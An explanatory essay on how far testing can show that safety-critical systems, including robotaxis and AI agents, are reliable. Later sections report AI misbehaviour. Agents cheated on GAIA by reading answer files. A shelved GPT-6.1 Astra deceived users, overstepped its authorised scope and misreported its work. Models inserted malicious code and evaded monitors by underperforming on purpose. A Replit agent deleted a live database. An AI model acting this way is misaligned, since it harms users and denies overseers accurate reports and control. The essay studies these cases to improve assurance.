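If a system's first failure could be a disaster, a regulator wants evidence of its safety before anyone depends on it. Testing the system for a long time is the obvious way to get that evidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that after a major system failure, the press and the public tend to say that the developers didn't test enough. Testing can support moderate safety claims very well, but showing that a failure is ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests, which makes the number impractical for the rarest failures.

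### What a clean test shows

Suppose a system passes *n* independent tests and has the same unknown chance *p* of failing each one. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true failure probability were higher than that, a clean run would have been less than 5% likely.

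After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, so the system could still fail three times in the next 1,000 attempts. At 99% confidence, the limit rises to about 4.6 in 1,000, as in the tables for engineers in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015).

Testing on this scale is practical for some safety-critical systems. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The original requirement was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. The regulators settled for one in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut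 the reactor down. Later tests on a realistic mix of demands supported the weaker figure with high confidence. In general, about 4,600 demands without a failure are enough for 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once per 1,000 demands.

Aircraft reliability is much harder to prove by testing. The tolerable rate for the worst failures is one in a billion flight hours, so a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine. This target is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

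### A million years of testing

Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait is 10 / −ln(1 − 10^−9), or about ten billion hours, which is 1.14 million years. Testing several copies at once divides the wait by the number of copies. The wait falls to 114,000 years with ten copies, the most they thought developers could usually afford, and to 114 years with 10,000.

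Even that is optimistic, because a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. By the 3/*n* rule, 10,000 copies would have to run for 342 years without a failure to give 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli also considered repairing the program after each failure and predicting the improvement, but the time required was still far too long to be practical.

Testers can work faster than real time when a system is rarely used. If a system is used once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could, in theory, cover the million years in 16 days. But flight-control software reads its inputs ten or more times a second, so a test on one machine takes about as long as the flight it simulates.

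Today's computers could simulate many flights at once, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), reviewing their own argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks each test as pass or fail is correct. A self-driving car that has avoided ten million simulated pedestrians may still hit a real one who behaves in a way the simulator's programmers never considered.

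Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper also shows that, without other evidence, a clean record is only weak evidence of future reliability. They assume complete ignorance about the failure rate before testing. After *t* hours without failure, the chance of surviving another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*), so the chance of surviving another *t* hours is only 50%. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving a billion more is about one in a million. Anyone who feels sure of the next billion hours after a 1,000-hour test must have been nearly as sure before it.

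### Why people trust aircraft software anyway

Aircraft makers have grounds for confidence before testing starts, because engineers have examined the design, traced the code to the requirements, and had other people check the result. But this work doesn't yield a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) points out that the aviation guidelines DO-178C explicitly do not assign one to software that meets them.

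The work can support a belief that the software has no faults, or at least none that matter. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, calls software perfect if it will never fail in a particular environment, and thinks that sufficiently simple software can achieve this. Nobody can be certain that a given program is perfect, but an expert can give a probability that it is. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find this easier than vouching for a tiny failure rate. If a program is short and simple and someone has proved much of it correct, there is a fair chance that its programmers got it completely right. It is much harder to think of evidence that a program definitely has faults but that they will cause a failure only once in a billion hours.

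A test without failures is far more informative when the system already had a good chance of having no faults. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, if engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults and it then runs for *n* hours without failing, they can expect about another 10*n* hours without failure. This 95% is the probability that the system has no faults, whereas the 95% in the 3/*n* rule is how often a bad system would fail the test.

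The calculation behind this kind of claim goes roughly as follows. With probability 0.95 the system never fails. With probability 0.05 it has faults and fails at some unknown rate λ per hour. After *n* clean hours, the chance that it survives another *m* is

(0.95 + 0.05e^(−λ(*n*+*m*))) / (0.95 + 0.05e^(−λ*n*))

Nobody knows λ, so a cautious engineer uses the value that gives the worst answer. That value lies in the middle, because a fault with a very high λ would almost certainly have shown up in the test, and one with a very low λ probably won't show up in the next *m* hours either. After 10,000 clean hours, for example, the most dangerous fault for the next 100,000 hours is one that causes a failure about once in 41,000 hours.

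| Period after *n* clean hours | Chance of no failure, starting from ignorance | Chance of no failure, starting from 95% confidence in no faults |
|---|---|---|
| The next *n* hours | 50% | At least 98.7% |
| The next 10*n* hours | 9% | At least 96.4% |
| The next 100*n* hours | 1% | At least 95.3% |

This is a simple case of *conservative Bayesian inference*. Bayesian methods start with a belief, stated as a probability, and update it with evidence. The usual version requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which no expert can justify. The conservative version needs only one or two beliefs that the expert can defend, and fills in the rest with the probabilities that make the system look worst.

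Bloomfield and Rushby add that engineers don't need enough evidence on the first day to cover a fleet's whole life. If a new aircraft type will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure may be enough to begin, and the first year's flying then supports a claim about the second. They call this bootstrapping. The earliest passengers face a higher estimated risk than later ones, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider acceptable as long as the risk is tolerable at every stage.

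Whether the remaining risk is tolerable depends mostly on the engineers' initial 95% confidence. In the worst case, a 3.6% chance of failure remains over those first 100,000 hours, whereas a rate of one failure per billion hours would mean a 0.01% chance. Few regulators would knowingly accept a 3.6% chance of losing an airliner. If the engineers had started out 99.9% confident, the same test would leave a risk of about 0.07%. Testing reduces the doubt somewhat, but the engineers must have removed most of it before the test.

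One possible source of 95% or even 99.9% confidence is the record of earlier products built in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula for this. If a method has succeeded in all *k* previous projects and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). Reaching 95% takes 18 successes in a row, and 99.9% takes 998. Makers of flight software have built similar designs for decades, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting the relevant statistics, such as how often a property that someone had "proved" later turned out to be false. Confidence in a new flight-control program therefore still rests partly on expert judgement. The good record of similar aircraft suggests that this judgement has been sound, but it can't show that the next program is fault-free.

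### A model that is known to make mistakes

The makers of a pedestrian detector have usually seen it miss people in their own test photographs, so they know its error rate is above zero. They therefore can't begin by saying that it probably has no faults.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) assume in their mathematics that the error rate of a learned classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into categories, cannot fall below some small positive number. As evidence, they cite years of benchmarks on which even the best pedestrian detectors kept making mistakes. They also argue more generally that a model trained on a limited number of examples from imperfect sensors only approximates the right answers.

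In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands and states no other belief about it. Before any tests, the worst case consistent with this belief is one failure in about 95 demands, because there could be a 1% chance that the system always fails. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst case improves to about one in 1,750, since a very unreliable system would have failed by then. But millions more could never improve it beyond one in 2,000. If the expert also thinks there is some chance that the system has no faults, this limit disappears, and enough tests without a failure can support a claim of any failure rate above zero, however low. The developers of a model with a known error rate cannot remove the limit in this way.

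They can still argue that the rate of dangerous failures is probably very low. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, imagine a company that is 90% sure, before its self-driving cars go on the road, that they will cause deaths at a hundredth of the human rate. The company would then need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with 275 million under the 3/*n* rule. If it were only 10% sure at the start, it would need 476 million.

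But the company would have to justify its initial 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could do so with a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop without using machine learning, because engineers can verify such a system in the traditional way. In that case, most of the initial confidence comes from conventional software. A single death would also undermine that confidence. By their formula, it would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, because a death is so hard to reconcile with the very low rate the company had believed in.

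Defenders of learned models reasonably reply that most errors don't matter. Aircraft software has many harmless bugs, and engineers claim only that it has no dangerous ones. Likewise, a detector could sometimes miss a pedestrian in a single image and still have no dangerous faults.

It could, but the developers need a reason to think so. A detector's misses are not independent, because the fog or odd costume that caused the first miss will still be there in the next image. If they were independent, a detector that missed one image in 1,000 would practically never miss ten in a row. Engineers can often show from a conventional program's code that a particular dangerous output is impossible, but developers of a detector mostly have to count dangerous failures directly, so 3/*n* still applies.

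Another reply is to make a claim about narrower conditions. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a car's safety monitor judged only at city junctions with traffic lights, in dry daylight, at about 22 to 34 mph. Collecting realistic tests for such narrow conditions is easier, and a model may well perform better in them. But under the 3/*n* rule, narrower conditions don't reduce the number of tests needed. In their made-up log, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions in these conditions, including two false alarms and two misses, where it failed to step in when it should have. The two misses raise the upper limit from 3/*n* to 6.3/*n*, or about one miss in 7,900 decisions. A company that wanted the same assurance for 100 different sets of conditions would need 100 such logs. The logs would also have to record which kind of error occurred, since Salako and Muhammad find that lumping misses and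 false alarms together can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

Claiming less works best when the job is narrow enough to specify completely. Engineers can check the drone collision-avoidance model against its table for every possible input, so they can reasonably claim that it probably has no faults relative to that table. A known error rate is also no obstacle where people can tolerate a moderate failure rate, because ordinary testing can measure it. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a vehicle on a farm or an industrial site might need fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 miles, if there was already good reason to expect a much lower rate.

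### Three systems compared

The table applies the 3/*n* rule to a flight-control program, a robotaxi fleet and an AI agent that takes a million actions a day, such as sending messages and changing files. The figure of a million actions a day is only an illustration.

| | Flight control | Robotaxi fleet | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failure** | Loss of the aircraft | A death | An action that does serious harm |
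| **Highest acceptable rate** | 1 per billion flight hours | 1.10 per 100 million miles | 1 per billion actions |
| **The same rate in hours** | 1 per billion hours | 1 per 3 million hours, at 30 mph | 1 per 24,000 hours |
| **Clean record needed** | 3 billion hours | 272 million miles | 3 billion actions |
| **Time needed** | 342 years, with 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop | 16 months, at 50 million miles a quarter | 8 years, with one agent |
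| **Main evidence before use** | Analysis of the code; similar older designs | Simulation, test driving, conventional backup systems | Tests in simulated tasks |

A one-in-a-billion limit is much less strict for the agent than for the aircraft, because it is set per action for the agent and per hour for the aircraft. The agent takes about 42,000 actions an hour, so it would do serious harm about 42,000 times as often per hour of operation.

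The robotaxi column updates a calculation that Kalra and Paddock made for the research organisation RAND in 2016. Americans were then dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have had to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe. No developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time, according to Fortune (2016), so proving safety this way seemed impossible. The American death rate in 2025 was 1.10, according to NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, so the required distance has barely changed, but Waymo's driverless cars have now driven about that far.

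But they did so while carrying the public, and Kalra and Paddock were asking about evidence before release, which those miles could not have provided. Waymo's cars have also been in fatal crashes, and each death increases the number of miles needed to show that a fleet is no worse than the national rate. With two deaths, a fleet would need about 570 million miles.

The human benchmark also depends on what one counts. The blog Driverless Future objects that RAND counted deaths instead of fatal crashes, even though one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes would raise the required distance by about 9%. Counting crashed vehicles, as Waymo's comparison does, lowers it by more. At the rate of about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles given by Teoh and colleagues, the required distance without a fatal crash falls to 136 million miles.

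Proving that robotaxis are *better* than human drivers takes more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that proving a 20% improvement would take about five billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the better fleet about 43, a difference barely large enough to rule out luck. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this method because it relies on a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, but the error is modest with 43 deaths.

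The public may demand far more than 20%. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a former head of Volkswagen who thought that even a tenfold reduction in deaths would be far from enough. To show that its cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 27 billion miles without a death. At 50 million miles a quarter, that would take about 136 years.

After a day without failures, the upper limit on the agent's failure rate is three per million actions, or three a day. After a year without failures, the limit is three a year. Running the agent faster doesn't lower the daily limit, because a faster agent also has more chances to do harm. For any system, a period without failures is consistent with about three failures in the next period of the same length.

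However, developers can run many copies of an agent at once, which is much cheaper than flying 1,000 aircraft. A thousand copies working on simulated tasks would complete three billion actions in three days. For agents, making the simulated tasks resemble real ones is therefore harder than running enough tests.

### What the calculations assume

All these figures assume that the tests match the system's operational profile, and small mismatches can matter a great deal. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working. Testing with good reception would not have revealed the dependence, however long it ran. Agents may pose an additional problem, because some language models appear to recognise tests and behave better in them.

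Another assumption is that the tests are independent and the chance of failure stays constant. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will have 35,040 clean hours by the end of 28 February 2020. The 3/*n* rule then gives a limit of about one failure in 11,700 hours, but the program will fail the next day. Running 35,040 copies for an hour each would produce the same number of clean hours and be even less likely to reveal the fault. Test hours from a robotaxi fleet have the same weakness if a power cut or a bad map can affect every car at once. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases where one failure may change the chance of another.

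The 3/*n* limit also holds only if someone notices every failure. Aircraft crashes are easy to notice, but nobody can carefully check a million actions a day. If reviewers catch only half of an agent's harmful actions, the limit after a record with no observed failures doubles to 6/*n*.

Daniels and Tudor conclude from such problems that engineers mostly shouldn't predict software failures statistically. Their examples are good reasons not to treat a long clean record as proof of safety, but the calculation can still show that a record is too short. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers in December 2025, agrees that the assumptions are normally wrong but still finds it useful to check whether a claim would hold if they were all true. If a company has driven ten million miles and says its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, the 3/*n* rule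 shows that its mileage can't support the claim.

The assumption developers break most often is that the software stays the same. Strictly, the count of clean miles or actions restarts with every new version, unless there is good reason to think the change did no harm. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much further testing such a reason saves. The company that was 90% sure of its cars releases an update after its 69 million clean miles. It needs no more miles if it is certain that the new version is no worse, about 19 million more if it is 99% sure, and about 170 million more if it is 80% sure. An agent's developer who replaces the model every month and can't say how the new one differs gets at most 30 million actions from each version. Even if all of them are clean, the developer can rule out only a rate above one harmful action in ten million, or three a month.

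## Whether a model's everyday errors foretell its dangerous ones

Testing can't measure the rarest failures directly, so people look for signs of them in the common ones. A hospital manager who has seen a chatbot invent a restaurant may hesitate to let the same model summarise patients' records. Whether that error is a good reason to hesitate depends on how it is connected to the errors the model might make in the summaries.

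### When a small failure is evidence of a large one

A minor fault is evidence of danger if dangerous systems have it more often than safe ones. Suppose one system in ten is dangerous. If 80% of the dangerous systems and 20% of the safe ones have a certain minor fault, finding it raises the chance that a system is dangerous from 10% to 31%. If 80% of both have it, finding it leaves the chance at 10%. Almost every app crashes sometimes, so a crash is only weak evidence that the maker was careless.

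Three conditions make a useful connection likely:

- The same component is at work in both places.
- The cause of the small failure can also produce the large one.
- The system meets similar inputs and circumstances in both uses.

A word processor and a flight computer normally share no code, but a company can use one general-purpose language model in both a chat app and a program that drafts notes for a clinic. Any fault in the model is then present in both.

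An everyday bug may not predict a failure in a safety-critical system even when the two systems share a component. If a genealogy app and a heart monitor use the same code for handling dates, a bug that affects only the year 1900 will cause errors in family trees but won't affect the monitor. A shared cause can matter even without a shared component, as with Heartbleed and the CrowdStrike outage, which came from the same kind of mistake in unrelated programs.

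Differences in use mostly affect how often a failure happens. A model that invents facts in a chat can probably invent them in a clinic too, but not necessarily at the same rate.

### Do more capable agents behave more reliably?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the common assumption that a model which solves more tasks will also be more dependable. They tested 15 models as AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each was run on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because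 an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature to zero to remove deliberate randomness. They also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and a language model checked the agent's actions for broken rules. From all this they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

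| Group | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|
| **Consistency** | Results, kinds of action, order of actions, and cost across repeated runs |
| **Robustness** | Success with and without tool failures, changed data formats, and reworded instructions |
| **Predictability** | Stated confidence with actual success, in three ways |
| **Safety** | How often the agent broke a rule, and how serious the violations were |

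Outcome consistency measures how consistent an agent's results are across repeated attempts at a task. If a share *p* of the attempts succeed, the task's score is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. For *p* = 0.9 the score is 0.8², or 0.64, so one failure in ten attempts lowers it by more than a third.

Two agents with the same accuracy can therefore score very differently. One might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail the tenth, for a score of 1. Another might have a 90% chance of succeeding on every task, for a score of 0.64. Only the first agent's owner can find out which tasks not to give it.

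An agent can score high for consistency and still fail most tasks. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the researchers publish their results, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, better than ten of the other fourteen. Five runs are also rather few for measuring consistency. An agent with an even chance of success on each run would average 0.2 over five runs instead of 0, because successes and failures seldom split evenly.

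The main finding is that reliability rose more slowly than accuracy. The overall reliability score, which averages the first three groups but not safety, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone reworded the task. Newer models' average confidence matched their success rate more closely, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at telling which tasks they had got right. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of attempting a task.

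The tracker's figures suggest a closer link between accuracy and reliability than this summary does. The six most accurate agents also have the six highest reliability scores. Between the least and the most accurate agent, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.85. Reliability has less room to rise, but it still rises only about half of the way to a perfect score, compared with about three quarters for accuracy.

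The researchers have corrected the work since they first circulated it. The original formula for outcome consistency gave 0 to any task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded in four runs out of five scored no better than one that succeeded in two. An agent with four successes now scores 0.36. The researchers also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. A file the agent could access contained the right answer, and some agents went straight to websites that host copies of the test. After fixing these problems, the researchers added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker has no results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed since.

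Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent's accuracy doesn't show whether its failures are predictable. They are responding to the objection that a capable enough model would automatically be reliable. They grant that an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent, but say current agents are far from that.

None of the twelve metrics is a failure rate of the kind that aviation uses. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate one for agents, because people haven't agreed what counts as a failure and because an agent may encounter any web page or instruction. Their argument is more convincing for a general assistant than for an airline's refund agent, which the airline could test on a sample of last month's requests.

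### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A developer can learn more from a test by looking for near misses. A language model that refuses a dangerous request may still have had a small chance of complying, because it picks its words partly at random. The developer can calculate this chance from the model's word probabilities or estimate it by repeating the request many times.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used elicitation probabilities, the chances that individual requests produce a given behavior, to predict failures that had not yet happened. Most of the risk comes from a few unusually effective requests, and a larger collection of requests usually contains a more effective one. The researchers found that the risk from the most effective request rises fairly regularly as the collection grows.

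Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, the forecast goes like this:

| Number of requests | Exponent | Chance for the riskiest request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
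| 10,000 | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 |

The developer could make this forecast without having seen any harmful answers. The researchers score each request as −ln(−ln *p*), where *p* is its elicitation probability. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, and extend the line.

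The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability that any one request in a larger set of 10,000 to 90,000 would produce the instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, they were off by a factor of about 50, so some of the other 28% must have been off by a factor of thousands. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was less than two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

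The researchers also asked a model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was bad, such as avoiding being shut down. They varied the standing instructions describing the model's job and forecast the highest probability of the bad answer under any of them. The forecasts were off by about 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 when the bad answer had never been the more likely one in the original sample, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

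These results are good for such small samples, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers used the same model throughout, knew which behaviour to look for, and drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source. They did not study what happens when users' requests change. The method can predict that a model will occasionally do something it almost did in testing, but not that it will fail in a way nobody thought to measure.

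OpenAI makes test requests more realistic by taking past conversations with an older model, removing that model's replies and having the new model write its own. Counting the undesirable replies gives an estimate of how often they will occur after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in GPT-5.4, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI also considers evidence from real use less vulnerable to models behaving differently when they are being tested. But the conversations are private, so outsiders generally can't repeat the exercise.

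Deployment simulation cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). A service that handles a billion messages a day could therefore have nearly 5,000 failures daily that the simulation cannot measure. That may be tolerable if the failures are rude replies, but not if they come from an agent that can delete a company's files.

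### Random errors and wrong aims

Some errors are more or less random, as when a model adds up a column of figures wrongly and gets it right on the next attempt. Other errors form a pattern in which the model's actions fit together and competently produce a result nobody wanted. A robot vacuum cleaner that digs up potted plants is a simple example. In cyber tests, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

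An AI agent can cause harm while competently pursuing a goal, whereas an app that crashes stops doing anything useful. The nearest case in conventional software is probably MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, which worked as designed while pushing the plane's nose down. But MCAS could only repeat one action that its designers had chosen, while an agent may find a way to its goal that its developers never considered.

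Ordinary use helps people predict random errors, because these turn up at some rate and can be counted. But a system with a wrong aim may behave perfectly well for as long as good behaviour serves that aim. The vacuum cleaner does an excellent job in every room without plants, so watching it clean those rooms would not reveal the problem.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of error language models make. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

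error = bias² + variance

A model's error is all bias if it picks the same wrong answer every time, and mostly variance if it picks among the answers at random. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *incoherence*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the Chinese model Qwen3 on programming tasks and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety.

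The models' errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty did not fully explain the pattern, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

Larger models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their errors were less random than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as random, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong aim.

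If they are right, it is fairly good news for anyone trying to predict or prevent failures. Averaging the answers from ten runs cuts the variance to a tenth, and the researchers confirmed this pattern with up to 32 runs. But averaging does not reduce bias, and it is little help once an agent has taken an action that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

The split between bias and variance doesn't quite match the split between wrong aims and random errors. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer in a share *p* of its runs and the right answer in the rest. Its total squared error is proportional to *p*, of which *p*² comes from bias and *p*(1 − *p*) from variance, so variance makes up 1 − *p* of the total. A model that competently deceived its user in one run out of 30 would therefore count as 97% incoherent, even if every step in that run served the deception.

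Hägele and colleagues also point out that their tasks had clear right answers, so the training goals were not seriously wrong. They worry that when developers train a model towards a poorly chosen goal, errors from that goal will come to dominate, because a more capable model makes fewer errors of other kinds. The models in the study are much less capable than those of late 2026.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

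OpenAI recently withheld a model over errors that look much less random. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October 2026 and expected in both ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what a user had asked without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done.

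OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. Within a month, it was clear that the next version had not continued this trend.

Overstepping instructions is particularly bad when the model also misreports what it did, because the false report makes the overstepping harder to notice. False reports also weaken the evidence from everyday use. If a model deletes a file it shouldn't have touched and then reports that everything went as planned, its user may count the task as a success. It would take repeated runs of the same tasks to find out whether GPT-6.1 Astra did such things consistently or only occasionally. Either way, OpenAI's tests found the problem before the model's public release, which counts against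 the view that only a record of everyday use can reveal how a model behaves.

### Four predictions compared

People in the studies described earlier tended to judge an AI by how easily a human could do the task it failed. The table instead compares four common predictions by what the everyday and dangerous cases have in common, starting with the soundest.

| Everyday observation | Prediction | Same component? | Same cause? | Similar conditions? |
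|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent fails when someone rewords a task | It will sometimes fail for this reason when working unattended | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| A chatbot invents facts | It will sometimes invent facts in clinical summaries | If the clinic uses the same model | Probably | Partly |
| A model behaves well in everyday use | It will be safe when the stakes are high | Yes | Unclear | No |
| An app crashes | An airliner's flight software will crash | No | Rarely | No |

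Customers phrase the same request in many ways, so an agent that is sensitive to wording will fail on some requests it could otherwise complete. On the Princeton tracker, the 15 agents lost between 4% and 24% of their successes when tasks were reworded. The most accurate agent, with 80% accuracy, lost 10% of its successes, so it would complete about 72% of reworded tasks.

An unattended agent differs from an assistant mainly in that nobody checks its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it runs unattended. How much harm a failure does depends on what the agent has permission to do. Most of the rule violations they found were of low or moderate severity, but they also mention an AI assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite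 instructions forbidding it. Sensitivity to rewording is therefore good evidence that an unattended agent will fail some tasks, but much weaker evidence that it will do something disastrous.

If the hospital's software uses the same model as the chatbot that invented a restaurant, the manager is right to worry about its clinical summaries. A language model learns to produce plausible text, and it can do so whether or not it has the facts. But a chatbot asked for a restaurant may have only its training to draw on, while a model summarizing a patient's record is given that record, so it should need to invent much less.

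But records have gaps. If a note mentions a drug without the dose, the model may invent a plausible one, much as it invented the restaurant, and with more dangerous results. The invented restaurant is therefore a good reason to test the summaries, especially on incomplete records, but a poor guide to how many will contain an invention. Checking typical summaries would give a much better estimate. A doctor who checked 300 and found no inventions could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 contain one.

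Millions of people use chatbots every day without coming to harm, but this is weak evidence that the models would be safe in charge of something important, because a dangerous model would probably behave well in most of those chats too. Suppose one model in ten would misbehave when the stakes are high, and that 99% of the safe models and 95% of the dangerous ones show no serious misconduct in everyday use. A clean record then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 9.6%.

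With the same made-up figures, one clear case of misconduct raises the chance from 10% to 36%. So a developer can reasonably shelve a model because it deceives people in ordinary tasks, but should not approve one for a power grid just because it has not deceived anyone in such tasks.

Good everyday behaviour is stronger evidence of safety when everyday use includes some of the dangerous situations. A billion messages will include some from people having a medical emergency, or from programmers who have given an agent access to a live database. A developer who finds those cases and checks what the model did learns far more than from the overall average. But this check assumes that a monitor can recognise misbehaviour. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found it less likely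 than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall, so the test result shows that the model can evade monitors, not that it tends to.

App crashes on a laptop are little evidence that an airliner's flight computer will fail, because the flight computer runs different code, its developers check that code far more thoroughly, and it does a narrower job. Programmers in both industries can misunderstand what a program needs to do, but that is true of nearly all software and gives no reason to distrust a particular airliner. Laptop crashes are better evidence about the airline's check-in computers, which may well run the same operating system.

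## Whether fixing failures makes a learned system reliable

When a small error does point to a dangerous fault, the obvious response is to fix the fault. Most people expect software to improve this way, with programmers correcting the problems users run into until few are left. This works well enough for a program whose occasional failures are tolerable, but it is too slow for aircraft software. With learned models, there is also some doubt about whether a fix has worked.

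### How quickly fixing bugs improves a program

A *reliability growth model* expresses this expectation as a formula. Testers run a program until it fails, programmers repair it, and the testers run it again. The model fits a trend to the times between failures and uses that trend to predict how reliable the newest version is, before anyone has tested that version for long.

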